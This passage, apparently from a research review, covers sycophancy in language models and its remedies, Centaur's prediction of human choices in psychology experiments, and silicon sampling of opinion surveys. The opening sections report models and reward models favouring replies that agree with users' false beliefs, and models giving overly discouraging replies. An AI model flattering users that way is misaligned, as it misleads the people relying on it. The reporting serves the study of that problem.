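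Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. In 95% of cases, it scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a correction with no explanation. When the correction included an explanation, the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The test was severe because each agreeing reply was the one a similar reward model rated best out of 4,096. Human raters usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sycophancy was also present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so approval ratings are probably not its only source.

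Agreement is often appropriate, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement with valid claims from agreement with doubtful ones in three collections of human comparisons. In Anthropic's collection, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. In Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement concerned valid claims.

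The collections differed most on false claims about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points on such claims. In Community Alignment it trailed by 2.3 points, so the bias depends partly on whose preferences a developer collects. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude, the evidence weakens the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. But they did not train models on these comparisons, and the analysis by Shapira and colleagues shows how training can magnify a small preference.

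An AI judge can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 admirable values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and had a model write grading instructions for them. The instructions for "supportiveness" penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". A small Llama model trained with instructions emphasising these values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% when trained with instructions emphasising the opposite values.

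Fourteen widely used models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.2% to 47.9% on the same prompts, which were designed to provoke sycophancy. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate by 7.0 points on average, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, so these figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in real use. They do suggest that offering more personalisation, one of OpenAI's responses to the April episode, carries a risk.

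### What approval measures that a fact checker cannot

Every statement in a reply can pass a fact check even if the reply is too long, misses the point or upsets the reader. Users notice these faults, and OpenAI still considers their votes useful because a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". To catch such faults, Chen and colleagues had to add a judge of overall quality to their factual reward.

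A model can also become too critical, a fault that checking facts would not reveal. In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

Human reactions also exposed the problem with GPT-4o, first through testers' unease and then through public complaints. Feedback is therefore best used as evidence about usefulness and tone, alongside a separate check on facts. It is a much weaker guide to whether a claim is true, especially when the voter already believes it.

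### Consistency training

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the Great Wall example, this penalty equals the 0.41 lead. But to apply it, the developer must be able to detect agreement and know which beliefs are false.

Consistency training needs neither. The developer adds the user's opinion to a neutral question, then trains the model to give the same answer it gave to the neutral version. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss as −Σ log π(y | x), where y is the original model's answer to the neutral question, π is the probability that the model in training assigns to that answer, and the sum covers every altered version x.

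Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested this approach at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They added a user's preference for a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions from several existing sets. They also tried a variant that trains the model's internal activations to match those for the question without the preference, over the text that both versions share at the end. They tested the models on MMLU, an academic exam. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of questions on which the model did not choose the wrong answer the user suggested, and the second is its accuracy when the user suggested nothing.

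| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9%, 61.0% | 61.7%, 61.6% | 64.0%, 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4%, 76.9% | 80.0%, 78.7% | 82.4%, 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1%, 65.9% | 74.0%, 66.0% | 73.3%, 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8%, 81.4% | 79.5%, 82.3% | 80.1%, 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 90.3% | 89.2%, 89.1% | 86.7%, 87.8% |

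Training each model on its own answers improved resistance by 10 to 13 points in the Gemma models and by 3 points in Gemini, which was already more resistant, with little or no loss of accuracy. Using the model's own answers matters, because Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The method also preserves mistakes. If the neutral answer is wrong, the model learns to repeat it even when the user is right, and a model that post-training has made overconfident stays overconfident. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of the method on two small models. The training set included 239 questions on which the user's hint was correct. Gemma's neutral answer disagreed with the hint on 144 of these, so training on answers taught the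 model to reject correct suggestions.

Gupta and colleagues then tested the models on questions they got wrong without a hint. Before training, the models followed right and wrong hints on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both far less, and right hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The training therefore discards useful information wherever users are right more often than chance. The protection also depended on where the hint appeared. All the training hints came before the question. When a hint came at the very end of the prompt, the two methods that train a model's internal activity removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence.

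Consistency training can make a model more sycophantic if its neutral answers are already sycophantic. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models on conversations in which the user gave a right answer to an arithmetic problem and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too. Training these models' activations for consistency raised the rate of such confirmations by 18.8 points on average. Across the methods they tried, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models but barely changed in the assistant versions. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the assistants' earlier training on human feedback, but those models had also had supervised fine-tuning, which could explain some of it.

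## Centaur: a model trained on ten million choices from psychology experiments

Instead of using people's votes on a model's answers, researchers can train a model to reproduce the choices people make in psychology experiments, mistakes included. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) and called the result Centaur. They present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Centaur predicts people's choices better than specialised psychological models do, but critics dispute how it does so and whether psychologists can learn anything from it.

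### The data and the training

Marcel Binz, a cognitive scientist at Helmholtz Munich, and his colleagues first assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. In many of the experiments, the participant repeatedly picks one of several virtual slot machines and learns from the payouts, a task psychologists call a multi-armed bandit. Others test how people remember, make risky decisions, learn categories or plan several steps ahead.

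The researchers rewrote every experiment by hand as English text. Each document covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw, each choice and any feedback. Experiments that can't be conveyed in words are therefore missing. Most participants came from rich Western countries.

Centaur was trained by supervised fine-tuning that leaves Llama's own parameters unchanged and trains only an adapter. If X is the input to a layer of the network and W is the layer's original matrix of parameters, the adapter changes the output from XW to XW + αXL₁L₂. L₁ and L₂ are thin matrices adjusted during training, and α scales their effect. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W contains 67 million numbers. Binz and colleagues chose a width, or rank, of 8 for the thin matrices, so L₁ and L₂ together contain 131,072. Across the whole model, the adapter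 adds 0.15% to the number of parameters. Training took about five days on one processor.

The loss is also restricted to the participants' choices. Psych-101 has about 24 tokens of text for every choice, so ordinary fine-tuning would mostly have taught the model to write instructions and descriptions of slot machines.

### Scoring a transcript

In one of the experiments, participants learn a hidden rule that sorts geometric objects into two categories, R and C. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reproduces part of a transcript. The first trial reads "You see a small white triangle. You press <<R>>. The correct category is R." The brackets mark the participant's choice. The table gives the first three trials, with invented probabilities to show how scoring works.

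| Object | Participant's choice | Correct category | Model's probability for that choice | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small white triangle | R | R | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Big white square | R | R | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Big black square | C | R | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the participant's choice. The average penalty, here 0.66, is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is log loss applied to human choices. Lower is better, and giving each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores ln 2, or about 0.69. On the third trial the participant was wrong, and the model would have scored better by giving that wrong answer a higher probability.

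No model can reach an NLL of zero if people are partly unpredictable. Suppose 70% of participants choose R in some situation, and nothing in the transcript distinguishes them from the rest. The best forecast is 70%, which scores 0.61 on average. A forecast of 95% scores 0.93, which is worse than guessing. To get the best NLL, a model therefore has to match the spread of human choices as well as the most common one.

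### New people, new stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 specialised models, including a version of prospect theory, which describes how people weigh risky gains and losses. They also tested it on experiments outside the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
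|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New number of slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the first test, on new participants, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Its NLL of 0.44 means that it typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. For the second test, Binz and colleagues took a treasure hunt from Centaur's training data and replaced its spaceships and planets with magic carpets. The third test added an extra machine to a two-machine task. The fourth tested logical reasoning, which no experiment in Psych-101 covers, using questions based on the US law school admission test.

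Some of these comparisons are too favourable to Centaur. Psychologists usually fit a specialised model to each participant, but here each specialised model used one set of parameters for everyone. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that this put the specialised models at a disadvantage. In the slot-machine test, the specialised model used parameters from the two-machine task. It scored 0.98, close to the 1.10 for guessing at random among three machines, so beating it means little. Centaur's training had also included tasks with more than three machines. Centaur's improvement over Llama is better evidence that the training carried over, and it also outperformed Llama on the other new tasks.

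Centaur's predictions reproduced some limits of human judgement. In one study, participants watched other players in simple economic games and tried to predict their moves. They did well with human players and badly with an artificial player whose moves had matching statistics. Centaur was right 64% of the time about the humans and 35% about the artificial player. People also tend to respond more slowly when a choice is uncertain, and a statistical model that used the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions explained 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the specialised models.

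### Whether the predictions depend on the task

People often repeat themselves, so a record of someone's earlier key presses helps to predict the next one, even without knowing what the keys do. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. In some experiments, Centaur still outperformed specialised models when they removed the task description, and in others it did worse than those models when they removed the history of choices.

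Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of four experiments in three ways. In one of these experiments, participants learn which trees grow best in two gardens, pressing I to plant a tree and J to reject it. The altered versions contained:

- the record of the session without the instructions;
- the choices alone, with no other text;
- the record of the session, with the instructions replaced by an order always to output J.

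Centaur beat the specialised models on all four experiments in the first and third versions, and on two of the four when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The evidence from the first and third versions is weaker than it looks, because both leave the trees and the points in the text, so a reader could work out much of the task without instructions. In the third version, the record also shows a participant who sometimes presses I despite the instruction, and a good predictor should expect that to continue. The version with choices alone is a stronger test because it leaves out what the participant was choosing between. But Liu and Ding had picked the four experiments on which Centaur did best, and it still did significantly better with the original text in every one. In Live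 Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, said that the wider programme "is not refuted" but that the burden of proof had shifted.

In August 2026, Oh and Gobet published a broader test. They trained their own models on Psych-101 and removed information in stages, using 27 experiments and eight models. The first stage removed the instructions. The second kept the wording of each trial but replaced its content with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points". The third left only the choices and a minimal list of possible answers. They measured what remained as

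R = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − NLL with the full text),

where k is the number of options, so ln k is the score of a random guess. If a model scores 0.44 on a two-option task with the full text and 0.48 without the instructions, R is 0.21/0.25, or about 0.84. A value of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the model does no better than chance.

| Text given to the model | Average R |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
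| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
| Choices only | −0.26 |

Masking the stimuli and feedback caused 75.7% of the total loss, removing the instructions caused 12.5%, and removing the wording of the trials caused 11.7%. This confirms Liu and Ding's finding that the instructions matter little, but it contradicts the idea that the history of choices is generally enough. Oh and Gobet's set included the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had used. Xie and Zhu's result held on those two tasks, but not on average across the set.

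The 75.7% figure probably overstates how much information the stimuli carry. A model that had only lost information could still guess, which would give an R of 0. Values below zero mean the models were confidently wrong, perhaps because the masked text was unlike anything in their training data. The eight models also had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result applies to Centaur only by analogy.

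Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the trained models' predictions in an experiment where people pick the odd one out of three objects and each trial is independent. It did change them in an experiment where people choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, as it should, because each offer depends on the previous answer. A model that simply continued a pattern of key presses would not be expected to show this difference.

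### Predicting the next choice and simulating a participant

Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting people. This requires the model to simulate a whole session, with its own choices fed back into the text, rather than predict a real participant's next choice.

A model can predict people's choices well but simulate them poorly. Suppose someone plays one of two slot machines for 50 turns, notices that the machine has stopped paying, and plays the other for 50 more. A model that always gives a 95% chance to repeating the last choice is badly wrong about the switch but nearly right about the 98 repeats, for an average NLL of 0.08. When the same model generates its own choices, it switches machines about once every 20 turns, regardless of what they pay.

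Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a task of this kind. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after 50 turns. The comparison players were simulated with a standard learning model, which limits what can be concluded from the test about human behaviour. Centaur predicted their choices better than the assistant version of Llama did. When Centaur played by itself, however, it adapted weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. Llama's own play was closer to the expected pattern.

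Two other tests used human data. In the horizon task, people make either one or six free choices between two machines, and they explore more with six because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the task itself, it did not explore more when it had six choices. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, people have to discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur was worse than the specialised model at both predicting and simulating people's choices, and it made far more errors than people do.

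Binz and colleagues had run their own simulations of the horizon task and reached a different conclusion. Centaur averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. The two groups measured different things, so both results could be right. But a model can score about as well as people without showing the effect the experiment was designed to reveal, and a researcher planning a new study needs the model to reproduce that effect.

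### Superhuman memory and the lack of a theory

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tried simpler tests. According to the *Science* news story *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. When prompted to respond quickly, it gave reaction times of one millisecond. A language model has access to all the text in its prompt, whereas a person has to hold the digits in memory. Training on Psych-101 evidently did not teach Centaur to reproduce this human limit in general.

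In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues add that even a model without these faults might explain nothing. A digital clock and a mechanical one can show the same time, but you would learn little about how one works by studying the other. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a related objection, that a system like Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. Centaur's failure to predict the artificial player doesn't refute this objection, because Centaur hadn't been trained on such players.

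When The New York Times (2025) asked whether Centaur pointed to a new theory of the mind, Binz conceded that it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box". He hopes it can serve as a benchmark that shows where existing theories fall short.

In an experiment re-examined in the *Nature* paper, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this strategy fitted the data better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. On a measure of misfit that also penalises extra parameters, the formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.

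The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They replaced the formula's strict tie-break with a weighted mix of the two rules, and the misfit fell to 71.7. The improved formula is a short, readable hypothesis about how people decide. The researchers found it by using Centaur's predictions as a guide, so at least in this case, a model that doesn't contain a psychological theory was useful for developing one.

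Oh and Gobet defend a similar role for these models. They accept that the models propose no mechanism, and suggest using them to estimate how much of the behaviour in an experiment is predictable. If a theory predicts much less than that, some predictable behaviour remains unexplained.

### How much size matters

The estimate would take little compute, because models far smaller than Centaur do as well on familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models from four families, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and varied the width of the adapters. With adapters of rank 8, the width Centaur uses, models with 3 to 8 billion parameters matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants. With wider adapters, models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters also matched it.

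Training on human choices improved NLL about ten times more than increasing the model's size. It lowered the NLL of the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, from 0.731 to 0.528. A 14-billion-parameter model that was also trained on human choices lowered it by only another 0.019. Each doubling of the number of participants improved the largest model's NLL by less than the one before, from 0.016 for the first doubling to 0.008 for the last.

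Size mattered much more on experiments that were not in the training data. Oh and Gobet tested eighteen of these, taken from Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. The eight models they compared most closely differed by at most 0.028 on familiar experiments but ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 on the new ones, where the largest model in each family did best.

Training on Psych-101 also helped less on the new experiments. On familiar experiments, all fourteen trained models beat a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters that had not been trained on human choices, but only three beat it on the new ones. A large model without this training may therefore predict behaviour in an unfamiliar experiment better than a small model with it.

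### Assistant training makes models less like people

Psych-201 contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Binz's group built it by inviting researchers to contribute data. It adds experiments on language, moral judgement and child development, as well as participant details such as age and nationality. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used the dataset to compare base models with their post-trained versions in three open model families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo).

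They measured how well each model predicted the responses of participants set aside for testing, and reported differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The post-trained models were worse in almost every direct comparison:

| Type of post-training | Average loss of fit (d) |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.11 |
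| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Processing images | 0.07 |

These effects are small but consistent, and they are growing. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the loss was 0.02 in Qwen 2, 0.04 in Qwen 2.5, 0.13 in Qwen 3 and 0.16 in Qwen 3.5. The base models meanwhile improved with each generation.

Overconfidence may explain part of why post-trained models have worse NLL than base models, but not all of it. Post-training often makes a model too sure of its top answer, which can worsen NLL a lot. In the earlier example, where 70% of people choose R, raising the forecast from 70% to 95% worsens the score from 0.61 to 0.93. But the model's top answer is still R, so it still predicts 70% of the choices correctly. Overconfidence alone would therefore leave post-trained models matching people's choices as often as base models do. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models matched them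 less often in experiments with a fixed set of options, so the most likely answers had changed too.

The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it by training models with and without rewards for correct answers. If they are right, the models became worse at predicting people partly because they stopped making common human errors.

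Post-training can also have the opposite effect when its target is human behaviour. Centaur predicted responses in experiments outside its training data better than the model it was built on, with an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This result is also the group's best answer to the criticism that Centaur had merely memorised patterns from its training data, but it concerns prediction and does not explain the failed simulations.

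Researchers often give an assistant a persona to make it more human. Binz and colleagues tested this by putting a short interview before each transcript, with the participant's real age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. The effect on predictions ranged from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.02. It was negligible even in developmental studies, where age is known to affect behaviour. Personas may still help a model match a whole population, which this test did not measure.

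### One person across several tasks

A person's behaviour in one task may predict their choices in another better than a description of them does. Researchers can't test this with Psych-101 or Psych-201, because neither dataset links the same person's sessions in different experiments. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) therefore collected a new dataset of 261,551 decisions made by 591 adults in the United States. It covers twelve tasks, three in each of four categories, and each person was assigned all the tasks in two categories.

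Their model, Cross-Centaur, reads a description of one task, a participant's full record in it and a description of a second task. It then predicts that participant's choices in the second task. As in Centaur's training, the loss counts only the choices. The table gives the NLL when the two tasks came from different categories, for example when the model predicted how someone would share money based on how they had played slot machines.

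| Task to predict | Qwen3-14B, no behavioural training | Centaur | Cross-Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | 0.883 | 0.828 | 0.787 |
| Risk and delay | 0.735 | 0.802 | 0.720 |
| Categories and estimates | 0.819 | 0.875 | 0.809 |
| Cooperation and fairness | 1.181 | 1.204 | 1.160 |

Cross-Centaur was the best in every category, but outside the slot-machine tasks it led the ordinary Qwen3 model by only 0.01 to 0.02. Centaur itself did worse than the Qwen3 model in those three categories, so training on single sessions from many people did not teach it to use information about a person from one task in another.

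Part of Cross-Centaur's lead could come from practice on these twelve tasks. To check, Asano and colleagues changed the record given to the model first, and found that the improvement depended on the record coming from the right participant. The model had therefore learned something about individuals, such as a general willingness to take risks, though these scores suggest that a person's behaviour in one task reveals only a little about their behaviour in a very different one.

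## Opinion surveys: accuracy gained and diversity lost

Centaur predicts what a person will choose next. Pollsters and social scientists more often want to know how a whole population would answer a question, and surveying real people is slow and expensive. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) proposed surveying a language model instead. They gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real US survey participants, with details such as age, race and party, and had it answer as each of them. Researchers call the result a silicon sample. Argyle and colleagues said a model has "algorithmic fidelity" if its answers reproduce the patterns of opinion in the groups described.

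A language model's average survey answers can be accurate. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, ChatGPT rated 11 social and political groups while answering as different people, and its average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study. But a model can match the average while giving a narrower range of answers than people do.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, therefore compared whole distributions. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of American adults, with the answers of the public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. They scored nine models by the average, over all questions, of

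1 − W/(N − 1),

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the people's, and N is the number of options. Identical distributions score 1. If everyone is at one end of the scale and the model is at the other, the score is 0.

All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the models was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Base models were closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. One of these, text-davinci-003, expressed the most common view among liberals and moderates but almost none of their disagreement, because it typically gave a single option a probability above 99%. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group helped only a little.

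Santurkar and colleagues warned developers not to try to maximise this score. No model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and a model that matched any group perfectly would reproduce that group's prejudices.

### How to get a spread of answers from a model

Santurkar and colleagues read the spread of answers from the model's probabilities for the tokens "A", "B", "C" and so on. A researcher can also collect many answers and count them, or ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each option. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared these approaches on political opinions, values in different countries and interest in books. The table gives the total variation distance between the model's answers and the human answers, where lower is better.

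| Model | Token probabilities | String of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Giving every option an equal share scores 0.36, so the token probabilities were worse than an uninformed guess. OpinionQA's results therefore partly reflect how Santurkar and colleagues measured opinions. The strings of answers are also imprecise, because even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would be off by 0.12 on average.

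Asking a model to state percentages probably works best because it turns the simulation into a question of fact, as in the knuckle example. A model can have learned the answer without being able to behave like a random member of the population.

Another method converts free text into ratings. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a version developed with Colgate-Palmolive, in which a model writes its opinion of a product and a program places that text on a rating scale by comparing it with reference statements. Across 57 product surveys, this reproduced the ranking of people's intentions to buy with about 90% of the reliability of a repeated human survey.

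Such results depend on the set-up. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports 252 silicon samples for the same two psychological scales, made with different models, prompts and settings. Reasonable choices led to different conclusions about how faithful the samples were. Even with a newer model, GPT-5.4, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that a fast and a slow way of sampling both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human ones.

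### Why accuracy and spread conflict

Suppose 50% of people choose answer 1 on a four-point scale, 30% choose 2, 15% choose 3 and 5% choose 4. A model has to predict each person's answer from these shares, without any information that distinguishes one person from another.

Spread retention is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers, which is 0.89 here.

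| What the model does | Accuracy | Spread retention | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.75 |
| Draws answers from the true shares | 36.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Gives each answer equally often | 25% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Draws from the shares in reverse order | 14% | 1 | 1.5 |

The 36.5% comes from 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05², the chance that a random draw from the shares matches a random person. A model that reproduces the population perfectly is therefore less accurate than one that gives everyone the most common answer. Researchers need all three measures, because spread retention can be perfect even when the answers are badly wrong, as the last row shows, and Wasserstein distance doesn't distinguish too little spread from too much.

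Accuracy and spread conflict here because the model lacks the information to distinguish people who answer differently. If it had a description that fully determined each person's answer, it could reach 100% accuracy and preserve the full spread of answers.

### The World Values Survey study

In September 2026, Ziaei's *The Limits of Simulated Societies* measured this trade-off with data from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, trust and morals. Each simulated respondent had a description of about 60 words covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general outlook. One describes a 68-year-old Roman Catholic man from Australia who is traditional, trusting and moderately active in his community. The test used 10,000 respondent-question pairs, drawn from twelve countries and six questions that the models had not trained on.

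Ziaei tested eleven existing models and then fine-tuned two of them on answers to fifteen other questions. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce each person's answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treated that answer as preferred and a different answer from someone else as rejected. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model either for matching the person's answer or for giving answers common in the person's country.

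One of the two was Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the base model Llama 3.1 70B. The institute released a version from each stage of post-training, so Ziaei could see at which stage the spread changed.

| Model | Accuracy | Spread retention | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
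| Tulu 3 after DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Tulu 3 (DPO version) with DPO on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Qwen with supervised fine-tuning on the survey | 52.9% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Qwen with DPO on the survey | 53.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen rewarded for matching the person | 38.6% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
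| Qwen rewarded for common answers | 47.5% | 0.21 | 0.84 |

The most accurate model, which was trained on descriptions of individuals, was right 57.9% of the time and kept half the spread of human answers. Always giving the most common answer to each question would score 52.6%, about the same as GPT-4o. Always giving the most common answer in the respondent's country would score 63.2%, higher than the trained model, though this figure uses the test answers themselves.

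Survey training did make the answers more realistic in one respect. It reduced Tulu's Wasserstein distance from 0.69 to 0.55, because the answers moved closer to the right part of the scale even though they also bunched together. The untouched base model had the lowest distance, 0.52, but the difference from 0.55 is well within the margin of error.

The largest loss of spread came during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of general post-training, before any training on the survey. Spread retention fell by about half, from 1.22 to 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than a point. This fits the finding by Binz and colleagues that assistant training makes models worse at predicting human choices. But some of the lost spread was probably noise, because the base model's answers varied more than people's do and were further from the right answer on average. The base model also received its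 questions in a different format, which may account for part of the change.

#### Nigeria and Britain

The best model's spread retention was between 0.70 and 0.87 in the five Western countries. It was 0.60 in China, 0.55 in Brazil, 0.25 in Kenya, 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria. Readers who looked only at accuracy would miss these differences, since the model was right more often about Nigerians (60.9%) than about Britons (53.5%).

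The base model showed no such gap between Western and other countries. The gap appeared after supervised fine-tuning, when retention was 0.81 in the Western countries and 0.43 in the others. Training on the survey widened the gap, lowering retention to 0.76 and 0.33. The Qwen models had almost no gap at any stage, so it isn't an inevitable result of post-training. Ziaei suggests that models are trained on less text from the countries with the lowest retention, but did not measure this.

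One question asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The best model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents. That was right 79% of the time, but the average answer was 2.23 in Nigeria and 3.44 in Kenya. GPT-4o also showed no spread on this question. An assistant should probably condemn wife-beating whoever is asking, but a researcher who used this model to plan a campaign against domestic violence in Kenya would conclude that nobody there needed persuading. (The survey didn't ask this question in Britain, which raises Britain's average retention.)

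A short description can't predict everything about a person, so some loss of spread is expected. Ziaei estimated that a model that gave the average answer for each description would retain 0.31 of the spread. Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya each retained less than the equivalent estimate for that country, so the model's answers missed differences between people that their descriptions did support. The Western countries retained about twice their equivalent estimates. Their greater diversity may partly be exaggeration, with the model's answers for a traditional Australian and a secular one differing more than those people's real answers do.

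#### Why the training had this effect

The example with shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5% helps explain the losses. Suppose everyone has the same description, and each person's answer is paired with that of a random person who disagreed. Answer 1 is then preferred in 58% of the pairs that contain both 1 and 2, which is odds of 1.4 to 1. At the setting Ziaei used, DPO trained to its theoretical end point would multiply the model's original odds of answer 1 over answer 2 by 1.4 to the 20th power, which is over 800. Actual training stops well short of this, but it still pushes the model towards a single answer.

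The reward for common answers has the same flaw. Each answer's score is its share divided by the largest share, so the four answers score 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Always giving the most common answer scores 1, while drawing from the true shares scores 0.73 on average. Ziaei's results with this reward therefore don't show that reinforcement learning in general destroys the spread of answers.

Supervised fine-tuning is different because it minimises log loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true shares. But Ziaei's main results come from a temperature of 0, where the model always gives its most probable answer. Even a model that had learned the shares in the example perfectly would answer 1 every time and show no spread.

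To check for this, Ziaei raised the temperature to 1, where a model samples answers according to its own probabilities. In the best model, only 3.7% of answers changed, and retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51. In the Qwen model trained with DPO, retention rose from 0.62 to 0.65 and the Wasserstein distance stayed the same. These two models had put nearly all their probability on one answer per description, so sampling couldn't restore the spread. Ziaei did not repeat the test on the supervised fine-tuned model, so that model's probabilities may contain more diversity than the table shows.

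#### Mixing in a second model

Ziaei also used the original Qwen model, which had no survey training, to answer for a random 5% of respondents. On the 8,005 pairs not used to choose that percentage, retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62, the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, and accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's retention rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

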